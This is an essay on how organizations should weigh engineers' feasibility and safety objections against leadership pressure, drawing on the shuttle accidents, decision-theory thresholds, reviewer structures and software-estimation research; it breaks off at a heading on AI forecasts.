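# How organizations should weigh engineers' feasibility and safety objections against leadership push

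## What counts as an objection, a push and an override

Organizations that build spacecraft, aircraft, medical devices or weapons rely on engineers and other technical staff to tell them what is feasible and what risks it carries. When the staff advise against a plan that leaders want, the leaders have to decide how much weight to give the advice, usually with a deadline close and incomplete evidence. Accident investigators, psychologists and scholars of engineering ethics have studied these disputes, which now also arise at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

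Staff object on two grounds. A *feasibility objection* is a claim that a plan cannot be done at all, or not in the time or at the cost proposed. A *safety objection* is a claim that going ahead carries an unacceptable chance of serious harm. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same words can express either.

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes battery packs for city buses tells her manager, "This will not be ready by June." She may mean that the packs can't be built by June because the supplier needs until August to make the cells. If the manager insists on June anyway, the packs still won't be ready, the company will lose money, and everybody will know by the first of July that she was right. Or she may mean that the packs will be built and working by June, but her team will not have finished testing whether one damaged cell sets fire to its neighbors. If the manager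 insists in that case, he gets the packs in June, but passengers carry the risk, and it may take years to find out whether she was right, if anyone ever does.

A feasibility objection can also turn into a safety objection. Suppose the cells really will be late, the manager refuses to move the date, and the team makes up the time by cutting the fire tests. The scheduling problem has now become a hazard, quite possibly one that nobody has objected to. Something like this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 and killed its crew. In *A Silent Safety Program*, Goodin quotes the accident investigators on an agency where nobody wanted to stand up and say "We can't make that date", and managers accepted more and more risk to keep to the schedule.

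*Leadership push* is pressure from those in charge to do something faster, more cheaply or more ambitiously than staff advise. It is an ordinary part of running anything, and plenty of good work would never get finished without it. An *override* is a decision to go ahead by someone who knows of an objection and has not resolved it. A manager who runs the missing test and finds nothing wrong has therefore not overridden the objection, and neither has one who never heard of it, however badly things turn out. During Columbia's last flight, engineers at two NASA centers exchanged worried e-mails about a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), those e-mails never reached the team of managers in charge of the mission. That failure needs a different remedy from the one needed when managers read such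 e-mails and go ahead anyway.

### Four outcomes and a lopsided record

An objection can be right or wrong, and leaders can heed it or overrule it. For a safety objection, the four combinations look like this:

| Objection | What happens | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Right, heeded | The firm delays or redesigns and avoids a real danger | A late or expensive product |
| Wrong, heeded | The firm delays or redesigns for nothing | A late or expensive product |
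| Right, overruled | The firm runs a real danger and usually gets away with it | Usually a success, occasionally a disaster |
| Wrong, overruled | The firm goes ahead at little risk | A success |

The third row says "usually" because a safety objection is a claim about a chance, so it can be correct even if no accident follows. Imagine that a hundred companies each overrule an engineer who correctly puts the chance of a fatal accident at one in twenty, and another hundred each overrule an engineer who sees a danger that isn't there. On average, five of the two hundred will have an accident. Each accident leads to an inquiry, which shows that the engineer's warning was sound. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that overruled engineers are always right and that overrides end in disaster. In fact, half the engineers were mistaken and 195 of the 200 overrides led to no accident,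 though 95 of those 195 were still bad bets, which their results wouldn't show. Companies that listened to their engineers wouldn't appear in the inquiries either.

So the public record heavily overrepresents overrides that ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. For feasibility objections, the bias is probably the reverse, at least in popular accounts of business, because founders who ignored their engineers and shipped on time have more reason to talk about it than those who shipped two years late.

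The shuttle program gives a rough idea of how many hazards an organization can accept besides the few that become famous. Accident commissions made two of the shuttle's known problems famous, the booster seals and the foam. When a shuttle part or system did not meet its requirements, managers could sign a waiver, a written decision to accept the risk and fly anyway. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that nearly 6,000 waivers were in effect when Columbia took off for the last time. Of these, 1,672 concerned critical systems, whose failure could destroy the ship and kill the crew.

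These figures overstate the number of overrides, perhaps by a lot. A single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers, and thousands of waivers covered obsolete parts or procedures. A two-year review cut the total to about 500. A waiver also doesn't imply that any engineer objected, since engineers had to analyze the danger and argue that it was remote before managers signed. One of the Columbia investigators told TIME that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. Still, even 500 is a large number compared with two, and the waivers that passed quietly were not necessarily all harmless. An earlier review team, which Kelly quotes, had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, kept managers from seeing the risks they were accepting.

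Another problem with learning from disasters is that people judge a decision by how it turned out. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points, even though the researchers had asked the students to judge only the thinking behind the decision.

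The original study of the heart case had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people online and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The design probably explains part of the increase, because each person in the new study saw only one ending, whereas many of the original students remembered their earlier answer and gave it again. Even participants who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when the patient lived.

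Outcomes are still relevant. Baron and Hershey allow that when we do not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable ground for suspecting a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. But a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. Disasters are good evidence of how an override goes wrong, such as who asked whom for proof or which message got lost, but they are close to worthless as evidence of how often overrides go wrong. Estimating that requires records made before the outcome was known, covering decisions that worked as well as those that failed.

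### Why neither side can simply have the last word

One simple rule is that leaders should always defer to engineers when safety is at stake. Another is that engineers should give advice and leave the decision to leaders.

The case for deferring to engineers is that they know the hazard. Goodin describes design engineers as working in "success space", where they try to make a thing function, and safety engineers as working in "failure space", where they imagine how it breaks. A project manager has little time to spend in failure space. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that program managers' jobs make them sensitive to cost and schedule, while the people who own the technical requirements are more sensitive to safety and rigor. A rule that leaders decide therefore gives the choice to people who understand the danger less well and have more reason to want to go ahead.

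If leaders always deferred to engineers, engineers would have to decide questions that engineering can't answer. A machine as complicated as the space shuttle never meets every requirement, and it would not have flown if any engineer could have grounded it over any shortfall. Delay can also hurt people. Someone has to weigh the risk from an untested fault in a heart pump against the deaths of patients waiting for one, and the engineer who found the fault has no special knowledge of those patients. Leaders are responsible for the cost, timing and purpose of the work, which affect how much risk is worth taking.

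TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision*, a teaching text for engineering students, treats the technical-sounding question "Is it safe to launch?" as a normative one, meaning a question about what people ought to accept, because no spaceflight is absolutely safe and somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough. Estimating how likely a seal is to fail at a given temperature is a *technical judgment*, while deciding whether that likelihood is acceptable, given what the flight is for and who is on board, is a *value judgment*.

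The law professor Steven Goldberg, in an essay that TU Delft reprints, uses "separatism" for the view that engineers should supply the technical judgment and managers or political bodies the value judgment. Separatism restrains bold engineers as much as cautious ones. Goldberg imagines a nuclear engineer who thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident over forty years of running a reactor is perfectly acceptable. A separatist would say that the engineer should not be the one to decide whether to accept that risk.

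This seems right as a first approximation, but it works only if the technical judgment reaches the decision-maker intact. Goldberg thinks that even a devout separatist would want an engineer to go outside the chain of command when managers are suppressing or distorting a technical finding and lives are at risk. There is also a large gray area where the data are thin. A technical question with poor data is still a technical question, and the people who understand the hardware are still the best placed to guess how it will behave. Managers at the manufacturer of the shuttle Challenger's booster made the mistake of reasoning otherwise on the night before its fatal launch in 1986. Because the engineers could not put a number on the danger from the booster's seal, the managers treated the question as a judgment call that belonged to management.

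NASA's current rules differ from both of the simple ones. For a risk to human safety, NASA's governance handbook (2023) requires three separate agreements. The people who will run the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must agree to take it, together with their supervisors. The responsible manager must formally accept it. The relevant technical authority must also agree, on the technical merits, that the risk is acceptable. A *technical authority* is a person or office that can withhold technical approval and does not report to the project's manager. NASA appoints and funds its technical authorities separately from the projects they watch, though the project manager remains responsible for the safe conduct of the work, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* page. Under the handbook's wording, technical authorities judge whether a risk is *acceptable*, as well as how large it is.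 This departs from strict separatism because it gives engineers a share in the value judgment.

### The path of an objection

An objection starts with evidence, which someone has to frame as a claim that others can assess. If the people nearest the work cannot settle the claim, it goes up to someone who can decide. After the decision, the organization may follow up, but it often does nothing.

The evidence is easier to judge when the firm already has a written *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An engineer with a worry can then point to the step in the argument that fails. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) has projects begin the safety case at the concept stage and develop it through design, manufacture and service. The Ministry lets a project pass a milestone with gaps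 in the case, provided that those responsible think through how to limit the system's use and enforce the limits. It also warns them against rushing this to meet the milestone.

Framing sets the *burden of proof*, the stated or unstated rule on whether staff must show that a plan is unsafe or its backers must show that it is safe. The rule hardly matters when the evidence is strong, but when the evidence is weak neither side can prove its case, and whoever carries the burden loses. Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia board, complained at a March 2003 hearing covered by Spaceflight Now that the shuttle program made people prove a thing unsafe before it would change anything. "The burden should be on the system to prove it is safe", he said. A safety case puts the burden on a plan's backers, as Gehman wanted.

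*Escalation* means taking an objection to a higher level because it was not settled where it arose. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a staff presentation, distinguishes a Formal Dissent from ordinary reasoned disagreement, which it describes as important in a healthy organization. Staff document a Formal Dissent and can take it up level by level as far as the head of the agency.

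A *veto* is the power of one person or body to stop a step that everyone else approves. *Recorded dissent* is a weaker power, a written disagreement that a named decision-maker must answer in writing. The leader can still go ahead but must give reasons.

As work continues after an override, new evidence comes in, some of it from *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm and by luck did not. An organization can also set a *reopening condition*, an observation chosen in advance that requires it to reconsider an overruled objection. The shuttle program had no such condition for foam. In October 2002, during the launch of STS-112, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that at the readiness review for the following flight, managers restated their earlier assessments of foam loss and cleared the shuttle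 to fly. Nobody brought up the STS-112 foam loss at the review before Columbia's last flight.

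## How to calculate whether an objection should stop the work

A leader who cannot resolve an objection in time still has to decide whether to proceed. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a short calculation for this. People will disagree about all three numbers it needs, but it helps show which disagreements matter and why a sensible leader might proceed despite one warning from an engineer and stop the work because of another.

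### The threshold

Take the engineer at the bus-battery company, who fears that one damaged cell will set fire to its neighbors. Let *p* be the probability that she is right. If she is wrong and the firm goes ahead, it gains *B*, the benefit of delivering in June instead of later. If she is right and the firm goes ahead, it loses *L*. Holding back counts as zero. L is an average, because faulty packs may never burn: a one-in-twenty chance of a fire that would cost 2,000 counts as a loss of about 100. Going ahead then yields, on average,

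(1 − p) × B − p × L

and this is above zero only when

p < B / (B + L).

If B is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. A manager who is 95% sure that the engineer is mistaken should still hold back, because the 5% chance that she is right is five times the threshold.

Suppose she instead warns that nobody can build the packs by June. If delivering on time would win a contract worth 5, and trying and failing would mean a loss of 1 from overtime and embarrassment, the threshold for stopping is 5/6, or about 83%. If the manager thinks it 70% likely that she is right, trying still yields 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 on average. He can rationally push for June even while telling her that she is probably right.

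The same rule usually gives a safety objection great weight and a feasibility objection little, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss (L) to the gain (B). Safety objections usually involve a large loss and a modest gain, such as two months saved, while an ambitious deadline often offers a large gain and risks only a small loss. But the label on the objection doesn't affect the calculation. If missing the date would bankrupt the firm, L might be four times B, and a 20% chance of failure would be enough to stop the plan. If the team would make the date by skipping the fire tests, the manager should use the 1% threshold from the first calculation.

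The formula also roughly divides the labor. Estimating p is a technical judgment, while setting B and L is a value judgment that requires weighing late buses against burned passengers. A manager who thinks the engineer's worry is overblown should be able to say whether he disputes her p or her L, since he has much less standing to dispute p.

### What an objection does to the probability

In the formula, p is the probability that the plan is dangerous after the manager has heard the objection. The manager can calculate p with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, using how often such plans are dangerous, how often staff object to dangerous plans, and how often they object to safe ones.

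Imagine 1,000 plans, of which 2% are dangerous. Staff object to 80% of the dangerous plans and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 16 objections to the 20 dangerous plans and 98 objections to the 980 safe ones. Of the 114 objections, 16 are correct, so an objection raises p, the probability that a plan is dangerous, from 2% to about 14%. With a 1% threshold, every objection should stop the work, even though most are false alarms.

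At 2%, however, the plan was over the threshold before anyone objected. What permits the firm to go ahead is that competent people looked and raised no objection. They stay silent on 4 dangerous plans and 882 safe ones, which brings p down to about 0.45%. An objection system therefore does more than block bad plans, because it also gives leaders grounds for confidence in the rest. Those grounds disappear if the staff object to everything, or if they are afraid to object at all:

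| Staff | Object to dangerous plans | Object to safe plans | p after an objection | p after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.45% |
| Constant objectors | 80% | 60% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Reluctant to speak | 30% | 2% | 23% | 1.4% |

An objection from a careful engineer raises p to 14%, but one from a constant objector raises it to only 2.6%. With L at 99, the threshold is 1%, so either objection should stop the work. With L at 19, the threshold is 5%, so only the careful engineer's objection should. An objection from someone reluctant to speak should alarm the manager more than usual, but silence from reluctant staff leaves p above 1%, so it does not justify proceeding when L is 99.

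The only fair way to measure an engineer's false-alarm rate is to check whether the faults she described were really there. A leader can easily get the rate wrong by counting every overruled warning that led to no accident as a false alarm, since most correct warnings that are overruled also lead to no accident.

Some people object for bad reasons, such as protecting their own project. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui use game theory to study how a firm can get the information in dissent while limiting this sort of opportunism. They propose "logic-based and balanced" rules for how people argue, which change what a person stands to gain or lose by objecting.

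### When a test is worth the wait

Often the manager has a third option, which is to test the objection before deciding. Suppose a test would settle for certain whether the engineer is right, and the delay costs *c*. After the test, the firm goes ahead and gains B if she is wrong, or stops with no further loss if she is right. Testing therefore yields (1 − p) × B − *c* on average. This is better than going ahead at once if *c* is less than p × L, and better than giving up if *c* is less than (1 − p) × B, so testing is worthwhile only if *c* is less than both.

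After a careful engineer's objection, p is 14%. With B at 1 and L at 99, the expected loss (p × L) is about 14 and the expected gain ((1 − p) × B) is 0.86, so the firm should be willing to give up to 86% of the gain to run the test. For the June deadline, with p at 70%, B at 5 and L at 1, the limit is the expected loss of 0.7, so a week's trial on the production line probably makes sense and a six-month study doesn't.

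Real tests miss some faults, so before ordering one, a manager should check whether any result would change the decision, rather than order it because it looks responsible. Of the 114 plans that drew an objection, 16 were dangerous. A test that catches 90% of real faults and never raises a false alarm would pass 1.6 of the 16, along with all 98 safe plans, which leaves p at 1.6% for a plan that passes. That is still above the threshold, so the manager would have to hold back whatever the result, and the test isn't worth running. A test that catches 95% would lower p to 0.8%, which is below the threshold, so it is worth running.

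Delay helps only if the firm uses the time to run a test or expects other new information. Waiting means lost revenue and may also harm people outside the firm, such as patients waiting for a heart pump, and c should include both. Sometimes a firm can learn by going ahead on a small scale, for example by running two buses without passengers for a month. That reduces L while the evidence comes in.

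### The shuttle estimates

The calculation assumes that somebody can estimate p, but estimates within one organization can differ by a factor of a thousand. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

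Suppose that losing a shuttle with its crew is 1,000 times as bad as one successful flight is good. A flight is then worth making only if the chance of losing the shuttle is below about 0.1%. The engineers' estimate of 1% is ten times that limit and the managers' estimate of 0.001% is a hundredth of it, so whoever chose which estimate to use in effect decided whether to fly.

The managers had little evidence for their figure. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) traces the habit to the Apollo moon program, where NASA gave up numerical risk assessment because its administrator feared that publishing the results "could do irreparable harm". Later, a contractor found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 flights. The contractor's NASA sponsor replaced this with 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, and called the change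 engineering judgment. NASA had some reason to distrust pessimistic estimates. One early Apollo calculation had predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the moon, but Apollo lost nobody in space. Jones attributes this to the forecast itself, which made everyone obsessive about reducing risk, but to people at NASA the analysts simply seemed to have been wrong.

Engineers also disagreed among themselves by a factor of 100 or more, so the split between engineers and managers was less clear than people usually suggest. For failure of the main engines alone, the lowest engineering estimate Feynman recorded was 1 in 10,000, from engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them. NASA engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The managers' figure was again 1 in 100,000.

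NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance of two or more losses would have been around one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. In January 1986, though, the shuttle had flown only 24 times, all safely. That record was practically certain at the managers' estimate and 79% likely at the engineers', so the successes that reassured the managers were almost no evidence for their number over the engineers'. Feynman looked instead at problems on flights that had returned safely, and at other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and he thought special care might get the rate somewhat below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

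NASA later used the shuttle program's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier milestones (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describes the method as starting at the end of the program and undoing the design changes. The calculated risk was about 1 in 12 for the first flight, about 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 at the end of the program. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had addressed its main causes, and that it dropped substantially only after events such as the two accidents had exposed them.

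If these figures are right, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. At 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is only about 8%, so either NASA had been lucky or the model somewhat overstates the early danger.

Just before the Challenger accident, NASA could not have known that the risk of a shuttle flight was 1 in 10, but it could have estimated something like 1 in 50. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. It cites one early prediction of 1 in 35 and another of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program in 2011, was therefore half right when he told Florida Today that "there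 was no way to know at the time" (quoted in Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*).

The same researchers also found that nuclear reactor cores had melted about four times as often as the first full risk study predicted, and perhaps ten times as often in the early years. A leader who receives a careful estimate of p for a new system should probably multiply it by roughly three to ten before comparing it with the threshold, because analysts can count only the dangers they have thought of.

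### Several reviewers

One response to uncertain judgment is to ask more people. Anyone who screens projects will reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, and in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how the arrangement of screeners affects the total number of errors. They call the arrangement a hierarchy if every reviewer must approve a project, which gives each one a veto, and a polyarchy if any one reviewer can approve it.

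Suppose three reviewers judge plans independently, and each approves 30% of bad plans and 90% of good ones. If all three must approve, a bad plan has a 2.7% chance of getting through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A good plan has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the reviewers block more than a quarter of good plans.

Whether this is worthwhile again depends on B and L. The last two columns of the table below give the average result per plan under each rule. In the safety case, 2% of plans are bad, B is 1 and L is 99. In the feasibility case, half the plans are bad, B is 5 and L is 1.

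| Rule | Bad plans approved | Good plans approved | Safety case | Feasibility case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 90% | 0.29 | 2.10 |
| Any one of three can approve | 66% | 99.9% | −0.32 | 2.17 |
| Two of three must approve | 22% | 97% | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 73% | 0.66 | 1.81 |

Three vetoes give the best result for safety but the worst for feasibility, where approving every plan without review would do better, yielding 2.0. A company that sends schedule disputes through its safety board is likely to end up doing very little. Even for safety, adding vetoes eventually stops helping. With these numbers, a fourth would lower the average from 0.66 to 0.63, because the loss from blocking more good plans would outweigh the benefit of blocking the few remaining bad ones.

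*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees and works out the best size and level of consensus, given that reviews cost money. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that the two pure forms are usually inefficient. In the table, this holds for feasibility, where two out of three does best, but not for safety.

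The 2.7% depends heavily on independence. One event can disable several supposedly separate parts, which engineers who design backup systems call common-cause failure. Boyer gives the example of three valves that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion uses. Allowing for a shared cause, at a rate drawn from experience with real equipment, raises the figure to about 1 in 21,000, or 47,000 times as high.

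Reviewers' mistakes can also have a shared cause. They may have read the same test report, trained at the same firm, or know what the chief executive wants. Suppose the test report is misleading for 20% of bad plans, so that every reviewer passes them, and each reviewer independently passes one in eight of the other bad plans. Each reviewer still passes 30% of bad plans, as before. But three reviewers with vetoes would now pass about 20% of bad plans, instead of the 2.7% they would pass if their mistakes were independent. Thirty reviewers would do barely better, so a second data source would help far more than a fourth reviewer.

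The same caution applies to counting objectors. If two careful engineers object independently, p rises from 2% to 57%, but if the second is only repeating what she heard from the first, p rises only to 14%, as it would with one objection.

### Staff who disagree, and staff who agree too easily

The calculation so far assumes a neutral leader, but real leaders have favorite projects. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a firm with two people, a decision-maker who picks the project and an implementer who has to carry it out. Each prefers some projects to others, and "dissent" in the paper means that their preferences differ.

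Even a purely selfish leader can benefit from staff who don't share her preferences. Staff who do share them work more happily, and Landier and colleagues count the loss of motivation as the downside of dissent. But an implementer with different tastes will put little effort into a project unless he believes it will succeed. The leader knows this, so she has a reason to choose on the evidence instead of her own preference. Because the staff know she has that reason, they can infer that the facts favor a project when she backs it, and they execute it better.

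Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) studied actual companies in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, counting an executive as independent if he or she had joined the firm before the current chief executive took over. Firms with fewer such executives were less profitable. This evidence is suggestive at best. Length of service is a crude measure of willingness to disagree, and a new chief executive who inherits a failing firm may well replace the old team, in which case the poor profits came first. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar also applied the model to banks, where a trader picks an investment and a risk manager can refuse it, and asked when even that arrangement fails.

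Agreement can also come from the way a firm pays people. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when a firm relies on subjective evaluations of performance, workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, even if nobody is vain or cowardly. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss pays an employee to estimate some quantity. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's answer only by comparing it with her own rough guess. The employee then does well by working out what the boss thinks and reporting that, so the boss gets back her own guess.

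This problem affects safety objections more than feasibility objections. The firm can check a forecast about the June deadline and reward whoever got it right, but it takes a great many flights to tell whether a risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and by then the people who made the estimates have already been promoted. Staff who conform in this way are like the reluctant group in the earlier table, whose silence does not bring p below the threshold.

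In the model, a boss should hide her opinion until the staff have given theirs. According to Overcoming Bias, real bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite, perhaps because their own bosses will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. Prendergast thought that firms might do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can, in theory, get both hard work and truthful reports. The simplest measure costs nothing and needs no contract, since the leader only has to get the engineers' estimate before announcing her own.

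### Where the formula strains

People will dispute p, as they did at NASA, but a leader can use the formula without deciding who is right. She can weight each estimate by how likely she thinks it is to be correct. Suppose she gives the engineers' 1 in 100 a 20% chance of being correct and the managers' 1 in 100,000 an 80% chance. Her overall p is about 0.2%, which is above the shuttle threshold of 0.1%, so she should not fly. To fly, she would have to be more than 90% confident in the managers' figure. Averaging favors the pessimists when the stakes are high, because even a small chance that they are right can push p above the threshold. A few people with alarming but baseless numbers could therefore block almost anything, so the leader has to ask how each side got its estimate.

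A harder problem arises when other people bear part of L. Suppose the battery company would bear only a tenth of the damage from a fire, and passengers the rest. Its private L is 9.9 instead of 99, and its threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. At a p of 5%, the firm expects to gain 0.46 by going ahead, but the firm and passengers together expect to lose 4. People outside the firm are also the least likely to know p. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's complaint that NASA's exaggerations had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in a dangerous machine as if it were an airliner. He wrote that astronauts, "like test pilots, should know their risks". Leaving the decision to whoever receives B works badly unless liability, regulation or a representative of the people at risk ensures that the decision accounts for the rest of L.

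The formula works least well when the possible loss is human extinction, as it is in some objections to advanced AI. As L grows, the threshold shrinks toward zero. If L includes all the people who might otherwise have lived in the future, almost any p above zero would rule out almost any plan. That can't be right as it stands, because the formula counts the risk of holding back as zero, and holding back may leave in place a risk of extinction from other causes that the project would have reduced. The organization then has to compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. Both numbers are very small and very uncertain, so it is easy to misjudge which is larger.

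Very small risk estimates are also less reliable than they look. If an analyst puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did, then the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the analyst's estimate. People also can't learn from experience here, as NASA did after losing two shuttles, or offset one bad result with many good ones.

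## Feasibility objections: how accurate they are and when overruling them paid off

A leader can sensibly push ahead despite a feasibility objection that is probably right if little would be lost by failing. She still needs some idea of how often staff are right when they say a date is impossible. The closest evidence comes from research on the estimates behind such objections.

### How long people think their own work will take

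People often expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late, a tendency psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honors theses when they would hand them in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. The averages understate the error because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

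In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days, but they took 10.7. The students put their chance of finishing on time at 74%, but only 37% did. Students who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so they were probably not just trying to make a good impression.

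In a third study, students thought aloud while they made a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about earlier work, and 3% were about what might go wrong. In a fourth, researchers told some students to connect their past experience with their prediction, and their optimism disappeared. A manager can do the same by asking how long the last three battery packs took before asking about the next one.

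Buehler and colleagues found that students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. A manager can therefore trust staff to know which of two jobs will take longer, even if both estimated dates are too early.

Buehler and colleagues studied students writing theses, but they also cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take.

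Deadlines seem to get work finished, which gives some support to leaders who set them. In the second study, students with an outside deadline predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, but 81% of them met the deadline, which was 12.9 days away on average. Their finishing times followed the deadline far more closely than their predictions did. This doesn't show that the students would have done the same work by an earlier deadline.

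### Software estimates and the manager's number

Software has the best-studied record of professional estimates. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of projects overran their effort or schedule estimates, by 30–40% on average. A later summary, InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, put the average overrun at around 30% and found little change in accuracy since the 1980s.

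A 1994 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy, gave a much higher average cost overrun, 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken's *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* gives good reasons to distrust that figure. Three surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average cost overruns of 33% or 34%. Standish's own breakdown of its data implies about 89%, and the firm said it had asked executives "to share failure stories". The inflated figure also made bad projects look respectable. One report used it to excuse a 146% overrun as better than the industry average.

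Suppose a team says a job will take ten months and the boss wants it in eight. She may suspect padding and settle on nine. If the team is typical and its schedule overruns by the same percentage as its effort, the job will take about thirteen months, so she has moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

When people who usually underestimate how long their own work will take say a date is impossible, their objection is more credible than it sounds, because even they can't see how to meet it. This applies only to staff who will do the work themselves. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish, and these observers guessed too late. An objection from another department, or from a reviewer who won't be writing the code, therefore doesn't get this added credibility. Neither does one from engineers who add a quarter to their estimates because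 they have learned that the boss cuts every estimate by a fifth.

Engineers' estimates may also reflect a number someone else gave them. In Aranda's (2005) *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, 23 people read the requirements for a software project and estimated how many months it would take. The documents included a remark by a client manager who admitted he had no experience with software. He guessed 2 months in one version, guessed 20 in another, and made no guess in the third. Average estimates were 6.8 months after the low guess, 17.4 after the high one and 8.3 after none. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little. The thirteen participants who had estimated real projects before were about as susceptible as the rest.

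Aranda and his supervisor, Easterbrook, published a conference paper under the same title in 2005. The experiment clearly showed that a high number pulls estimates up. People often cite it as proof that a pushy boss gets optimistic estimates, but its evidence for that is weaker. The difference between estimates made after a low guess and those made after no guess was not statistically significant, with nine people in one group and six in the other, and most of the 23 participants were graduate students. Aranda suggests that estimators may already be so optimistic that a low anchor has little further effect.

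Larger experiments give stronger evidence that irrelevant information sways professionals. Aranda (2012), in *Software development estimation biases*, describes one in which Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad hired 374 working developers. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) found that anchors shifted professionals' estimates by about 1.2 standard deviations, and by about 0.7 among those who had attended a workshop on such biases. The workshop helped mainly against high anchors, but leaders who push usually supply low ones.

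Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a job would need and others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question produced much lower estimates for the same work. A boss who asks "What can you get done by June?" will get a more optimistic answer than one who asks how long the whole job takes, and will probably believe it.

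### Forecasts of AI

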